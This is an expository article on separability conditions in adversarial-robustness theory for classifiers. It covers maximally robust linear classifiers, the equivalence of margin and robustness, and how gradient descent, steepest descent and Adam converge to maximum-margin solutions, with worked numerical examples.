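# Separable training data as a condition for robustness guarantees, and what interpolation by large neural networks does and does not secure

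## Four properties that are called separability

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. A training algorithm produces the rule by adjusting the parameters of a function until its labels agree with a collection of examples, the training set. Altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can often change the label that a trained classifier, especially a neural network, assigns to it. Adversarial robustness is resistance to such alterations. A robustness guarantee is a theorem that a classifier keeps its labels under every alteration up to some size.

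Many of these guarantees assume that the training data are separable, which roughly means that examples with one label can be told apart from examples with the other. But researchers use the word for at least four conditions, and a theorem that holds under one can fail under another.

### Classifiers, networks and perturbations

In the two-label case, the training set is a finite list of pairs (x_i, y_i), where x_i is a list of d numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel) and the label y_i is +1 or −1. A classifier is a function φ from inputs to real numbers, and its prediction is the sign of φ(x). It labels a training point correctly when φ(x_i) and y_i have the same sign, which means y_i φ(x_i) > 0. The simplest kind is the linear classifier φ(x) = w·x + b, where w has one weight for each input coordinate and b is a constant offset. Its decision boundary, where φ is zero, is a line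 in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in general.

A neural network computes φ in layers. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, write this step as a_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ a_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ), with σ(u) = max{0, u}. The final layer omits σ and returns a single number. With σ in the hidden layers, φ is continuous and piecewise linear, so the decision boundary can bend, whereas any number of layers without σ would compute only a linear function. The architecture is the number of layers and the number of units in each. All networks with the same architecture form a class of classifiers, usually written Φ.

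An adversarial perturbation of an input x is a vector δ of size at most ε for which φ(x + δ) and φ(x) have different signs. The size of δ depends on the choice of norm. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries of δ, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. For an image, an ℓ∞ limit therefore allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once, while an ℓ1 limit restricts the total change across all pixels to ε.

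A perturbation of size ε can shift a linear classifier's score w·x by at most ε times the dual norm of w. The dual norm is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ perturbations, the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 perturbations, and the ℓ∞ norm for ℓ1 perturbations. With w = (1, 1), the largest shift is 2ε under an ℓ∞ limit, about 1.41ε under ℓ2, and ε under ℓ1.

Ordinary training looks for the φ in Φ with the smallest average loss ζ(y_i φ(x_i)), where ζ is a decreasing function such as exp(−z), so that confident correct answers cost little. Adversarial training replaces each term by its worst value near the example:

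minimise over φ in Φ the average over i of max { ζ(y_i φ(x_i + δ)) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

The method requires fixing the radius ε in advance, which Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, count as its main drawback. At ε = 0, the method is ordinary training. When ε is very large, every input is within ε of every training point, and the best classifier always predicts the more frequent label. For linear classifiers, the inner maximum has a closed form. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, show that the worst loss on a point is ζ(y_i w·x_i − ε‖w‖_*), where ‖w‖_* is the dual norm.

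### The definitions, on four points

Four points in the plane are enough to distinguish the properties. Let (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the label +, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) the label −. This set is the textbook XOR problem.

A training set is *linearly separable* if there are w and b with y_i(w·x_i + b) > 0 for all i. For finite sets, this is equivalent to the convex hulls of the two classes not meeting. (The convex hull of some points is the set of all their weighted averages.) If the hulls shared a point, a separating linear function would be positive there, as an average of positive values, and also negative, as an average of negative ones. If the hulls are disjoint, the perpendicular bisector of the shortest segment between them separates the classes. In the example, each hull is a diagonal of the square, and both diagonals pass through the origin, so no line separates the four points. The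 inequalities also show this, since adding the conditions for the two + points gives b > 0 and adding those for the two − points gives b < 0.

A training set is *separable by a class* Φ if some φ in Φ satisfies y_i φ(x_i) > 0 for all i. Linear separability is the special case in which Φ consists of the linear classifiers and nothing else. A ReLU network with two hidden units separates the four points:

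f(x) = σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂) − 1 = |x₁ + x₂| − 1.

It returns exactly +1 on both + points and −1 on both − points. It has nine parameters, counting every weight and offset.

A training set is *robustly separable at radius ε* by Φ if some φ in Φ satisfies y_i φ(x_i + δ) > 0 for all i and for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The label must now hold throughout a ball around each training point, and the answer depends on the norm. The network f changes its sign where |x₁ + x₂| = 1. To get there from any of the four points, a perturbation has to shift x₁ + x₂ by 1, and by the dual-norm rule this takes a size of 0.5 in ℓ∞, about 0.71 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ1. So f is a witness for robust separability at every radius below those values. A slightly larger network does better:

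g(x) = ½(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|),

which needs four hidden units, two for each absolute value. Its sign is the sign of x₁x₂ and its boundary is the pair of coordinate axes. It also returns exactly +1 and −1 on the training points, but it keeps their labels at every radius below 1 in all three norms.

The *half-distance* h is half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels, and the fourth property is that h is positive. This property does not involve a classifier. In the example, any two points with different labels differ by 2 in one coordinate and agree in the other, so h = 1 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. No classifier can improve on g, because at a radius of h or more, the balls around the closest pair of oppositely labelled points both contain their midpoint. A classifier robust at that radius would have to give the midpoint both labels.

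### What implies what

If data are linearly separable, any class that contains the linear classifiers can also separate them. ReLU networks with at least two units in each hidden layer are such a class, because w·x + b = σ(w·x) − σ(−w·x) + b and further layers can pass the value on in the same way. The converse is false, and the four points are a counterexample.

Robust separability at some radius implies ordinary separability by the same class, because δ = 0 is one of the allowed perturbations. The converse depends on the radius. If φ is continuous, as every ReLU network is, and has the correct sign at every training point, then the sign stays correct in some small ball around each point. There are finitely many points, so the smallest ball has a positive radius, and φ separates the data robustly at that radius. The radius can be small. With the constant 1.99 in place of 1, the two-unit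 network still labels the four points correctly, but an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.005 changes the predicted label of a + point.

Without continuity, even this weak result fails. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) construct a counterexample in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. They take m points, all labeled +, whose surrounding balls do not overlap. For each subset of the points, they define a classifier that outputs + everywhere except at one chosen spot inside the ball of each point in the subset. All 2^m classifiers label the m points correctly, but only the classifier for the empty subset is robust at the radius of the balls. Without that classifier, the class still separates the points but does not robustly separate them at that radius. The construction is artificial, since it was designed to prove a result about learning, but it shows that a classifier's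 values at the training points constrain its values nearby only if the class imposes that constraint.

A positive h is the weakest of the four properties. It means only that no input appears in the training set with two different labels. Each of the other three implies it, since no function can return two signs at one input, and robust separability at radius ε implies the stronger statement h > ε. A positive h also guarantees that some robust classifier exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* with a function equal to half the difference between the distance to the nearest − point and the distance to the nearest + point, divided by a constant. On a finite training set, the sign of this function gives each input the label of the nearest training point. This classifier is robust because, after a perturbation smaller than h, a training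 point is still less than h from where it started and more than h from every point with the other label.

But this argument does not guarantee that the classifier is linear or belongs to any other class fixed beforehand. Requiring a linear classifier can greatly reduce the robustness available, as an example with three points shows. Suppose (−10, 0) and (10, 0) are labelled + and (0, 1) is labelled −. The half-distance in ℓ2 is about 5.02, and the nearest-point rule tolerates every perturbation smaller than that. A line also separates the points, but a linear classifier that is positive within ε of both + points is also positive within ε of their average, the origin, which is at distance 1 from the − point. So no linear classifier is robust at a radius of 0.5 or more, about a tenth of what the half-distance permits. If the − point is moved to the origin, h barely changes, but the data are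 no longer linearly separable.

### The same words for different things

The term "r-separated" has two meanings in this literature. Yang and colleagues call data "r-separated" when the classes are at least 2r apart, which is a condition on distances. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) calls a distribution "linearly r-separable" when some linear classifier makes no error within radius r of any example, and sometimes shortens this to "r-separated". It cites Yang and colleagues' finding that real data tend to be well separated as a reason to study the linear case. That finding is a reason to study well-separated data, but distance alone does not guarantee linear r-separability. The four points are r-separated in the distance sense for r = 1, but they are not linearly r-separable for any r.

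| Term in the paper | Paper | Property in the terms defined above |
|---|---|---|
| linearly separable | Faghri and colleagues | linearly separable |
| shattered | Montasser and colleagues | separable by the class under every possible labelling of the same inputs |
| linearly r-separable | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | robustly separable at radius r by linear classifiers |
| (ε, q)-separable | Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi | robustly separable at radius ε by linear classifiers with b = 0 |
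| r-separated | Yang and colleagues | half-distance of at least r |
| separation constant | Kim and colleagues | the half-distance h, in ℓ2 |

A finite set that is linearly separable always has a gap between the best hyperplane and the points on either side, but a linearly separable distribution, which some of the definitions in the table cover, may not. For example, suppose inputs fill the intervals from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1, and the label is the input's sign. A linear classifier can always be right, yet it is not robust at any positive radius, because examples come arbitrarily close to zero from both sides.

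Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also restate robust separability for linear classifiers. After rescaling the weights, the condition is that some w with dual norm at most 1/ε satisfies y_i w·x_i > 1 for every i. This is linear separability with a bound on the dual norm of the weights, and the bound shrinks as the radius ε grows.

### The claim about large networks

Faghri and colleagues define a maximally robust classifier as, in effect, a member of Φ that labels the whole training set correctly under the largest possible perturbation. The perturbation radius is therefore part of the solution, whereas adversarial training requires choosing it beforehand. The definition assumes that some member of Φ labels every training point correctly, since otherwise there is nothing to maximise over. They acknowledge this as the definition's downside but add that in most deep learning settings it is "not a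 concern", because the models are large enough to interpolate, meaning that for any dataset some φ satisfies φ(x_i) = y_i.

This is nearly right as a statement about the definition. Interpolation gives y_i φ(x_i) = 1 > 0, so the function class separates the data. "Any dataset" is slightly too strong, because no function can fit both labels when the same input occurs with two. Yang and colleagues found such a duplicate in SVHN, a standard set of house-number photographs.

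The theorems in the same paper rest on a different property. The lemma that the maximally robust linear classifier is the maximum-margin one assumes linearly separable data, as do the corollaries on which optimisers, architectures and regularisers lead to that classifier. The architectures are linear networks, with no σ between the layers. Adding parameters to a linear network does not let it separate more datasets, because it still computes w·x + b. A linear network with a million weights cannot separate the four points that the nine-parameter ReLU network fits exactly. The paper's guarantees therefore cover only linear classifiers, although its reassurance about interpolation concerns networks with non-linear boundaries. The paper lists the extension to non-linear models among its limitations and says that this needs additional assumptions.

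## The maximally robust classifier and where its definition needs separable data

Faghri and colleagues credit their definition to Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, who work on robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must stay valid for every value that uncertain data might take. In this case the uncertain data are the training inputs. A maximally robust classifier in a class Φ is a φ that solves

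maximise ε, over φ in Φ and ε ≥ 0, subject to y_i φ(x_i + δ) > 0 for all i and all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If φ labels every training point correctly, the allowed values of ε run from zero up to its robust radius, and the problem is to find a φ whose robust radius is as large as possible. The radius itself is usually not allowed, because a perturbation of exactly that size can land on the decision boundary, where φ is zero and the strict inequality fails. "Largest" therefore means the upper limit of the allowed values. There can be several solutions, since doubling φ changes no sign and classifiers with different boundaries can have the same robust radius.

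### Constraints instead of an average

Besides fixing ε in advance, adversarial training averages losses over the training points. The definition above has no loss function and sets a condition for every training point, so meeting the condition at some points cannot make up for failing it at another. Faghri and colleagues think this is better suited to security settings, where a single wrong prediction is already a vulnerability.

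The averaging matters even when ε has the right value. Faghri and colleagues argue that a classifier can have a low average loss and still misclassify a point. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 training points and the loss at a point with worst-case score z is exp(−z). One classifier has a worst-case score of 0.1 at every point, so it is always right, but only by a small margin, and its total loss is about 90.5. Another has a worst-case score of 3 at 99 points and −4 at the last one, which it gets wrong. Its total loss is about 59.5, so minimizing the adversarial training loss favors the second classifier. This comparison assumes that scores are bounded, for example because the weights have a bounded norm. Otherwise, multiplying the first classifier's scores by a large constant would bring its loss close to zero.

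### One point that no classifier can fit

The constraints always cover δ = 0, so if every member of Φ misclassifies some training point, not even ε = 0 satisfies them and the problem has no solution.

Suppose the best classifier in a class misclassifies one of a million training points. It violates the constraints, as does a classifier with half a million errors, and the definition does not rank one above the other. Adversarial training would still produce a classifier, because the average loss is defined for every φ. The four XOR points of the previous section have no maximally robust linear classifier, but they do have a maximally robust classifier among ReLU networks with four hidden units, since the network g attains the upper limit h = 1.

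### Three equivalent problems for linear classifiers

For linear classifiers the definition reduces to something much easier to compute. Suppose that φ(x) = w·x + b, that both labels occur in the training set, and that the training set is linearly separable. Faghri and colleagues show that three problems are then equivalent, in the sense that a solution of any one of them gives a solution of the others after rescaling:

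- the robust problem: maximise ε subject to y_i(w·(x_i + δ) + b) > 0 for all i and all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε;
- the margin problem: maximise ε subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ ε for all i and ‖w‖_* ≤ 1;
- the norm problem: minimise ‖w‖_* subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for all i.

The proof starts by removing δ from the robust problem. By the dual-norm rule, the worst perturbation lowers y_i(w·x_i + b) by exactly ε‖w‖_*, so the constraints become

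y_i(w·x_i + b) > ε‖w‖_* for all i.

The next step is to divide by ‖w‖_*, which is possible only if w is not zero. This is where separability first enters. A classifier with w = 0 gives every input the same score b, so it is wrong about one of the two labels. On separable data some classifier is right about both, and its w cannot be zero. (If all the training points had the same label, w = 0 would be right everywhere and the robust radius would be unlimited, so the argument also uses the presence of both labels.) After the division, the robust radius of a separating classifier is

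r(w, b) = min over i of y_i(w·x_i + b) / ‖w‖_*.

This is the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point, measured in the norm that limits the perturbations.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves r unchanged, so we can fix ‖w‖_* = 1. The radius is then the smallest value of y_i(w·x_i + b). The margin problem maximises the same quantity but also allows ‖w‖_* < 1. On separable data this makes no difference, because if the smallest value is positive and ‖w‖_* < 1, scaling w and b up until ‖w‖_* = 1 increases that value. The optimum therefore always has norm 1.

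To derive the norm problem, take a solution of the margin problem with value ε and set w′ = w/ε and b′ = b/ε. The constraints become y_i(w′·x_i + b′) ≥ 1, and ‖w′‖_* = 1/ε. A larger ε therefore means a smaller norm, and the best radius is 1 divided by the smallest norm. This step also needs separable data, because dividing by ε requires ε > 0. Without separability the norm problem is infeasible, since any w and b that satisfied its constraints would separate the data.

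The norm problem contains neither ε nor δ. It is also convex, so the average of two feasible solutions is feasible and has a norm no larger than the average of their norms. Any local minimum is therefore a global one, and standard software can find it. Much research on which separating classifier a training algorithm finds concerns this problem or the margin problem, and Faghri and colleagues use the equivalence to turn those results into statements about robustness.

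No linear classifier has a robust radius above half the distance between the convex hulls of the + and − points. The best linear classifier attains this bound, so it is useful for checking solutions. To derive it, let p be any weighted average of the + points and q any weighted average of the − points. A classifier that satisfies the margin constraints has w·p + b ≥ ε and w·q + b ≤ −ε. Subtracting gives 2ε ≤ w·(p − q) ≤ ‖p − q‖, and the bound follows by choosing p and q to be the closest points of the two hulls.

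Linearity matters most in the step that removes δ. For a linear φ, the worst perturbation lowers the score by the same amount at every training point, and that amount depends only on w. For a network, the amount can differ from point to point. In an appendix, Faghri and colleagues replace ‖w‖_* with the dual norm of the gradient of φ at each training point, which is correct if φ is exactly linear over the region that matters. The formula fails for the network σ(10x + 1) − σ(10x − 1) − 1 on the real line, with a + point at 1 and a − point at −1. The network is flat near both points, so its gradient there is zero and the formula sets no limit on the radius. The true radius is 1, because the network changes sign at x = 0.

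### Two points and three norms

Let (2, 1) have the label + and (−2, −1) the label −. Adding the two constraints of the norm problem eliminates b and gives 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. With b = 0, this inequality implies both constraints, so the problem is to find the shortest w that satisfies it.

For ℓ2 perturbations the dual norm is also ℓ2, and the shortest w points along (2, 1). The solution is w = (2/5, 1/5), whose length is 1/√5, so the best radius is √5, or about 2.24. For ℓ∞ perturbations the dual norm is |w₁| + |w₂|. A unit of w₁ contributes twice as much to the constraint as a unit of w₂ and adds the same amount to the norm, so all the weight goes on the first coordinate. This gives w = (1/2, 0) and a radius of 2. For ℓ1 perturbations the dual norm is the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|, so raising the smaller weight to match the larger does not increase the norm. The solution is w = (1/3, 1/3), and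 the radius is 3.

The upper bound confirms all three radii. The points differ by (4, 2), which has length 2√5 in ℓ2, 4 in ℓ∞ and 6 in ℓ1, and each radius is half the corresponding length.

Scaling a classifier changes none of its predictions, so the table below uses whole-number weights. Each entry is (2w₁ + w₂)/‖w‖_*.

| Classifier | Decision boundary | Radius in ℓ2 | Radius in ℓ∞ | Radius in ℓ1 |
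|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = (2, 1) | 2x₁ + x₂ = 0 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 2.5 |
| w = (1, 0) | x₁ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| w = (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 | 1.5 | 3 |

Each classifier is best in exactly one column. The ℓ2 solution withstands ℓ∞ perturbations only up to size 5/3, since subtracting 5/3 from both coordinates of (2, 1) gives (1/3, −2/3), which lies on the ℓ2 solution's decision boundary. The classifier w = (1, 0) still labels that input +. "Maximally robust" is therefore defined only relative to a norm.

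Choosing the wrong norm reduces the radius modestly in two dimensions, but can reduce it greatly in many dimensions. Suppose a + point has 1 as its first coordinate and 0.1 as each of a hundred others, and the − point is its negative. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate achieves the best ℓ∞ radius, which is 1. The ℓ2 solution uses all 101 coordinates and has an ℓ∞ radius of 2/11, or about 0.18.

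The two-point set also shows why adversarial training depends so much on the choice of ε. Take ℓ2 perturbations and the loss exp(−z). At ε = 1, scaling up any of the three classifiers in the table drives the worst-case loss toward zero, so the objective does not single out (2, 1). When ε is just below √5, scaling up drives the loss toward zero only for directions close to (2, 1). At ε = √5, the lowest possible average loss is 1, and every nonnegative multiple of (2, 1) attains it, including w = 0, which makes no prediction. Above √5, w = 0 is the only optimum.

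In practice, adversarial training can still do well with the right radius. Faghri and colleagues drew 100-dimensional inputs from a normal distribution and labelled them with a random linear rule. Adversarial training found the maximally robust classifier when they set ε to its maximal value, which they had computed separately. Without that value, they had to search for ε by training several models.

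### Allowing some loss

Some data sets are not separable by the class at hand, and Faghri and colleagues give a version of the definition for this case. It no longer requires a correct label at every perturbed training point. Instead, the average worst-case loss must not exceed a number ξ ("slack"):

maximise ε subject to: the average over i of max { ζ(y_i φ(x_i + δ)) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } is at most ξ.

This version requires choosing ξ, much as adversarial training requires choosing ε. Faghri and colleagues say that it also restores the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They do not pursue it further, partly for this reason and partly because it is harder to solve.

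The trade-off can be abrupt, as the earlier example shows. Its three points are (−10, 0) and (10, 0), labelled +, and (0, 1), labelled −, and the best linear radius in ℓ2 is 0.5. Suppose the loss is the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − z}, which is zero once the correct score reaches 1. For a linear classifier, the three worst-case losses add up to at least 2 − (1 − 2ε)‖w‖₂, so their average can be below 2/3 only if ε < 0.5. Any ξ below 2/3 therefore gives the radius 0.5 and three correct labels. At ξ = 2/3, however, the constant classifier φ = 1 becomes feasible. It mislabels only the − point, and since no perturbation affects it, ε is unlimited. If the − point moves to the origin, the data are no longer separable. Then a ξ below 2/3 gives no solution, and a ξ of 2/3 or more gives the constant classifier.

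In less extreme cases the slack version returns a finite ε, but it is unclear what the number measures. Place five + points at 2 on the real line, four − points at −2, and a stray + point at −4, and consider classifiers wx without an offset. For ξ between 0.3 and 1, the solution is ε = 2 − 0.6/ξ, so a slack of 0.4 gives ε = 0.5 and a slack of 0.6 gives ε = 1. But w is positive in all of these solutions, so the decision rule is always the sign of x. This rule misclassifies the stray point and classifies the other nine correctly under any perturbation smaller than 2. The reported ε therefore changes with the slack while the decision rule stays the same, and it does not correspond to any robust radius.

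A more familiar method for non-separable data is the support vector machine (SVM), which in one form minimises

λ‖w‖_* + the sum over i of max{0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)}.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that training an SVM with such a penalty is equivalent to solving a robust optimisation problem. As restated in *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011), the SVM minimises the largest total hinge loss that perturbations of the training points can cause when the sizes of all the perturbations add up to at most λ.

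The worst-case hinge loss and the SVM objective agree for every w and b only when the data are not separable. A perturbation of size s raises the hinge loss of a point by at most s‖w‖_*, so the whole budget λ adds at most λ‖w‖_*. It adds exactly that much if all of it goes to a point whose correct score is 1 or less. On non-separable data every linear classifier has such a point, because it misclassifies some point or leaves it on the boundary. On separable data a classifier may have no such point. In the two-point example with λ = 1 and ℓ2 perturbations, w = (2, 1) gives both points a correct score of 5, and spending the whole budget on one point lowers its score only to about 2.8. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore 0, while the SVM objective is √5.

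This form of robustness differs from a robust radius because it limits a sum of losses under a shared budget, and the classifier can still misclassify individual training points. If each of the n points has its own budget ε, as in adversarial training, the term ε‖w‖_* moves inside each hinge loss. The SVM objective with λ = nε is then an upper bound on the worst-case loss and generally does not equal it.

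### Negative margins

Faghri and colleagues also remark that "maximum margin classification does not require linear separability", because some classifier with ε < 0 can satisfy the margin constraints. The constraints are always feasible, but this does not guarantee that the margin problem, as they state it, yields a useful classifier. With ‖w‖_* ≤ 1, setting w = 0 and b = 0 satisfies every constraint at ε = 0. On non-separable data no classifier reaches a positive ε, so the optimal value is exactly zero and a classifier with ε < 0 is never optimal. For the XOR points, w = 0 and b = 0 is the only optimum, and it assigns no label to any input.

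Negative margins do appear if one fixes the norm at 1. Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2021), in *Tractability from overparametrization*, study this problem for linear classifiers without an offset. They note that replacing "norm equal to 1" with "norm at most 1" is harmless when the margin is positive, because lengthening a shorter w increases its margin. When the margin is negative, shrinking w improves it instead, by bringing every wrong score closer to zero. The norm therefore has to stay fixed, which makes the problem non-convex, because the average of two different vectors of length 1 has length less than 1.

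Losing convexity can make solutions harder to find. Montanari and colleagues analyse random inputs whose labels are either random or depend partly on a linear rule. They prove bounds on how many points per dimension a classifier with a given negative margin can accommodate. They also analyse an algorithm based on linear programming, and observe that solutions exist for larger numbers of points than the algorithm can handle. They leave open whether other algorithms do better.

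Even an exact solution can be a poor classifier. On the XOR points with ‖w‖₂ = 1, the line x₁ + x₂ + 1 = 0 attains the largest possible margin, −1/√2 (about −0.71), but it misclassifies every point except (1, 1), each at distance 0.71. The line x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0 classifies three of the four points correctly but has a worse margin, about −2.12, because its one misclassified point is that far from the boundary. Maximising a negative margin limits how far the worst point is on the wrong side of the boundary, not how many points are misclassified.

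A negative margin also describes favourable shifts, not adversarial perturbations. If the margin is −m, each training point would reach the boundary or the correct side after some favourable shift of size at most m. A negative ε has no meaning in the robust problem, because no perturbation has negative size and any classifier would therefore satisfy the constraints.

Montanari and colleagues describe a case where a negative margin is reasonable. Suppose the true inputs are linearly separable with margin κ₀, but noise of size up to r₀ > κ₀ has shifted the observed inputs. The correct direction then has a margin of at least κ₀ − r₀ on the observed data. With κ₀ = 1 and r₀ = 1.5, this bound is −0.5, so it makes sense to look for classifiers with a margin of −0.5 or better. These include the correct direction, but they may also include classifiers that mislabel some of the true inputs.

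On non-separable data, the three problems are no longer equivalent. The robust problem and the norm problem have no solution, and the margin problem has an optimal value of zero. The slack version, the SVM and the fixed-norm margin can each produce a classifier, but none gives a radius within which all training labels hold.

### The inputs that the guarantee covers

When the data are separable and a maximally robust classifier exists, Faghri and colleagues note that the constraints ensure perfect accuracy only near the training set, meaning at the training points and within the robust radius r of them. If a new input is at distance a < r from a training point, the classifier gives it the same label as that point and keeps that label under further perturbations smaller than r − a. The label is correct only if the new input belongs to the same class as the training point.

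For an input farther away, the distance to a linear classifier's boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖_*, still gives the size of perturbation the prediction tolerates, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. In the two-point example, the input (2, −3) is at distance 4 from the nearer training point in all three norms, so it is outside every ball. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ solutions label it + and the ℓ1 solution labels it −, although each is maximally robust in its own norm.

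## How training reaches the maximum margin on separable data

A convex solver can find the maximally robust linear classifier by solving the norm problem. Practitioners usually train classifiers by taking small steps that lower an average loss instead. Neither the loss nor the steps are defined in terms of a margin, but on linearly separable data the steps still lead to a maximum-margin classifier. This is an example of implicit bias, an algorithm's tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data.

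### Weights that grow without bound

Gradient descent repeatedly replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η the step size. Let L(w) be the average of exp(−y_i w·x_i), leaving out the offset b for now. If w separates the data, then 2w also separates them and has a lower loss, because every score y_i w·x_i is positive and doubles. So no separating w minimises the loss.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that no other finite w minimises it either. They take a vector w* that separates the data and compute

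w*·∇L(w) = −(average over i of exp(−y_i w·x_i) · y_i w*·x_i).

Every term in the average is positive, so the gradient is never zero. But gradient descent with small enough steps drives it towards zero, which is possible only if every correct score grows without limit. The loss therefore tends to zero while the length of w tends to infinity.

Predictions depend only on the direction of w, and the direction does converge. Each step adds to w a weighted sum of the vectors y_i x_i, with weights exp(−y_i w·x_i). Once w is long, a point with a correct score of 20 has a weight e^10 times smaller than a point with a score of 10. Only the points nearest the boundary, the support vectors, still affect the direction. In the limit w is a non-negative combination of them, which is the optimality condition of the norm problem in ℓ2. Soudry and colleagues prove that

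w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t counts the steps, ŵ solves the norm problem and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. The result also covers the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−z)), which behaves like exp(−z) for large z.

The loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks only as 1/log t. For example, suppose nine + points lie at (1, 1) and one − point at (−1, 1). The best boundary is the vertical axis, with w = (1, 0) and a robust radius of 1 in ℓ2. Gradient descent from w = 0 with η = 1 first moves to w = (1, 0.8), which classifies all ten points correctly but has a radius of only 0.16. The + points then push w₂ up and the − point pushes it down, until it settles near ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.1. Meanwhile, w₁ grows roughly as ln(0.6t), so the direction of w turns slowly towards (1, 0). The radius reaches 0.9 after about 160,000 steps, 0.95 after about 10 billion, and 0.99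 after more than 10^48.

Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, proves that w roughly aligns with the maximum-margin direction much sooner than these rates suggest. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the maximum margin is γ, the early guarantee typically holds up to a cosine of about √γ between w and that direction. For γ = 0.01, the cosine is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, and a classifier at that angle may not separate the data. Early alignment may help explain why training progresses quickly, but it does not provide a robust radius.

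### A different optimiser for each norm

Gradient descent belongs to a family called steepest descent. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, define its step as η times the vector v that minimises

∇L(w)·v + ½‖v‖².

The first term favours directions that lower the loss, and the second penalises long steps. With the ℓ2 norm, v is the negative gradient. With ℓ1, the method is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry. With ℓ∞, it is sign gradient descent, which uses only the signs of the gradient and changes every weight by the same amount.

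For the exponential loss on separable data, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that steepest descent in any norm maximises the smallest value of y_i w·x_i/‖w‖ in the limit, where ‖w‖ is the norm that defines the step. Faghri and colleagues combine this theorem with the equivalence of margin and robustness to show that steepest descent in one norm gives maximal robustness to perturbations measured in the dual norm (their Corollary 1). This follows because the robust radius is the smallest value of y_i w·x_i divided by the dual of the perturbation norm, applied to w.

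The two-point set from the previous section, (2, 1) labelled + and (−2, −1) labelled −, shows the pairing from the first step. The negative gradient is always a positive multiple of (2, 1), so each method moves in one fixed direction from w = 0.

| Method | Norm of the step | Direction on the two-point set | Perturbations with the largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | (2, 1) | ℓ2 |
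| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | (1, 0) | ℓ∞ |
| Sign gradient descent | ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | ℓ1 |

Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, yet it gives the best protection against ℓ∞ perturbations, which can change every input coordinate at once. The dual norm for these perturbations is the sum of the absolute weights, which stays small when a classifier relies on a few useful weights. For ℓ1 perturbations, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, so the best defence is to keep the weights even, as sign gradient descent does.

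The pairing also depends on the loss. With the squared loss (w·x_i − y_i)², Gunasekar and colleagues show that the limit of steepest descent can depend on the step size, and that for general norms it need not be the solution of smallest norm even with infinitesimal steps. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest w with w·x_i = y_i, when one exists, but this w can have a small robust radius. Suppose (1, 0) and (3, 1) are labelled +1 and (−1, 0) is labelled −1. The maximum-margin classifier w = (1, 0) has a radius of 1 and gives (3, 1) a score of 3. Interpolating the labels as numbers requires that score to be exactly 1, which forces w = (1, −2) and cuts the radius to about 0.45, less than half of what the data allow.

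Corollary 1 also leaves out the offset b. Faghri and colleagues suggest addressing this by adding a constant 1 to every input or by subtracting the mean of the data. Soudry and colleagues point out that the constant input changes the limit, because gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖². With a + point at (4, 1) and a − point at (0, 1), the maximum-margin boundary is x₁ = 2, at distance 2 from both. Gradient descent with the constant input tends to w = (½, −½) and b = −½, which gives a radius of only about 1.41.

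Subtracting the mean fixes this example but can make others worse. In the nine-to-one set, the mean is (0.8, 1), so the + points move to (0.2, 0) and the − point moves to (−1.8, 0). No classifier without an offset then has a radius above 0.2, although a radius of 1 is possible on the original points. The corollary is correct for classifiers without an offset, but neither remedy extends it to all linear classifiers.

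### Adam

Many practitioners use Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A small stability constant κ in the denominator prevents division by zero. Its default value in PyTorch is 10⁻⁸.

The constant κ in Adam's denominator determines which margin Adam maximizes in the limit. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, start from two earlier results on separable data. With κ = 0, Adam approaches the largest margin relative to the largest absolute weight, which in the terms used here is maximal ℓ1 robustness. With any positive κ, it eventually approaches the largest Euclidean margin, which is maximal ℓ2 robustness. While the gradients are large compared with κ, the two averages nearly cancel and Adam behaves like sign gradient descent. On separable data the gradients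 shrink towards zero, so a positive κ eventually dominates the denominator and the updates become proportional to the gradient.

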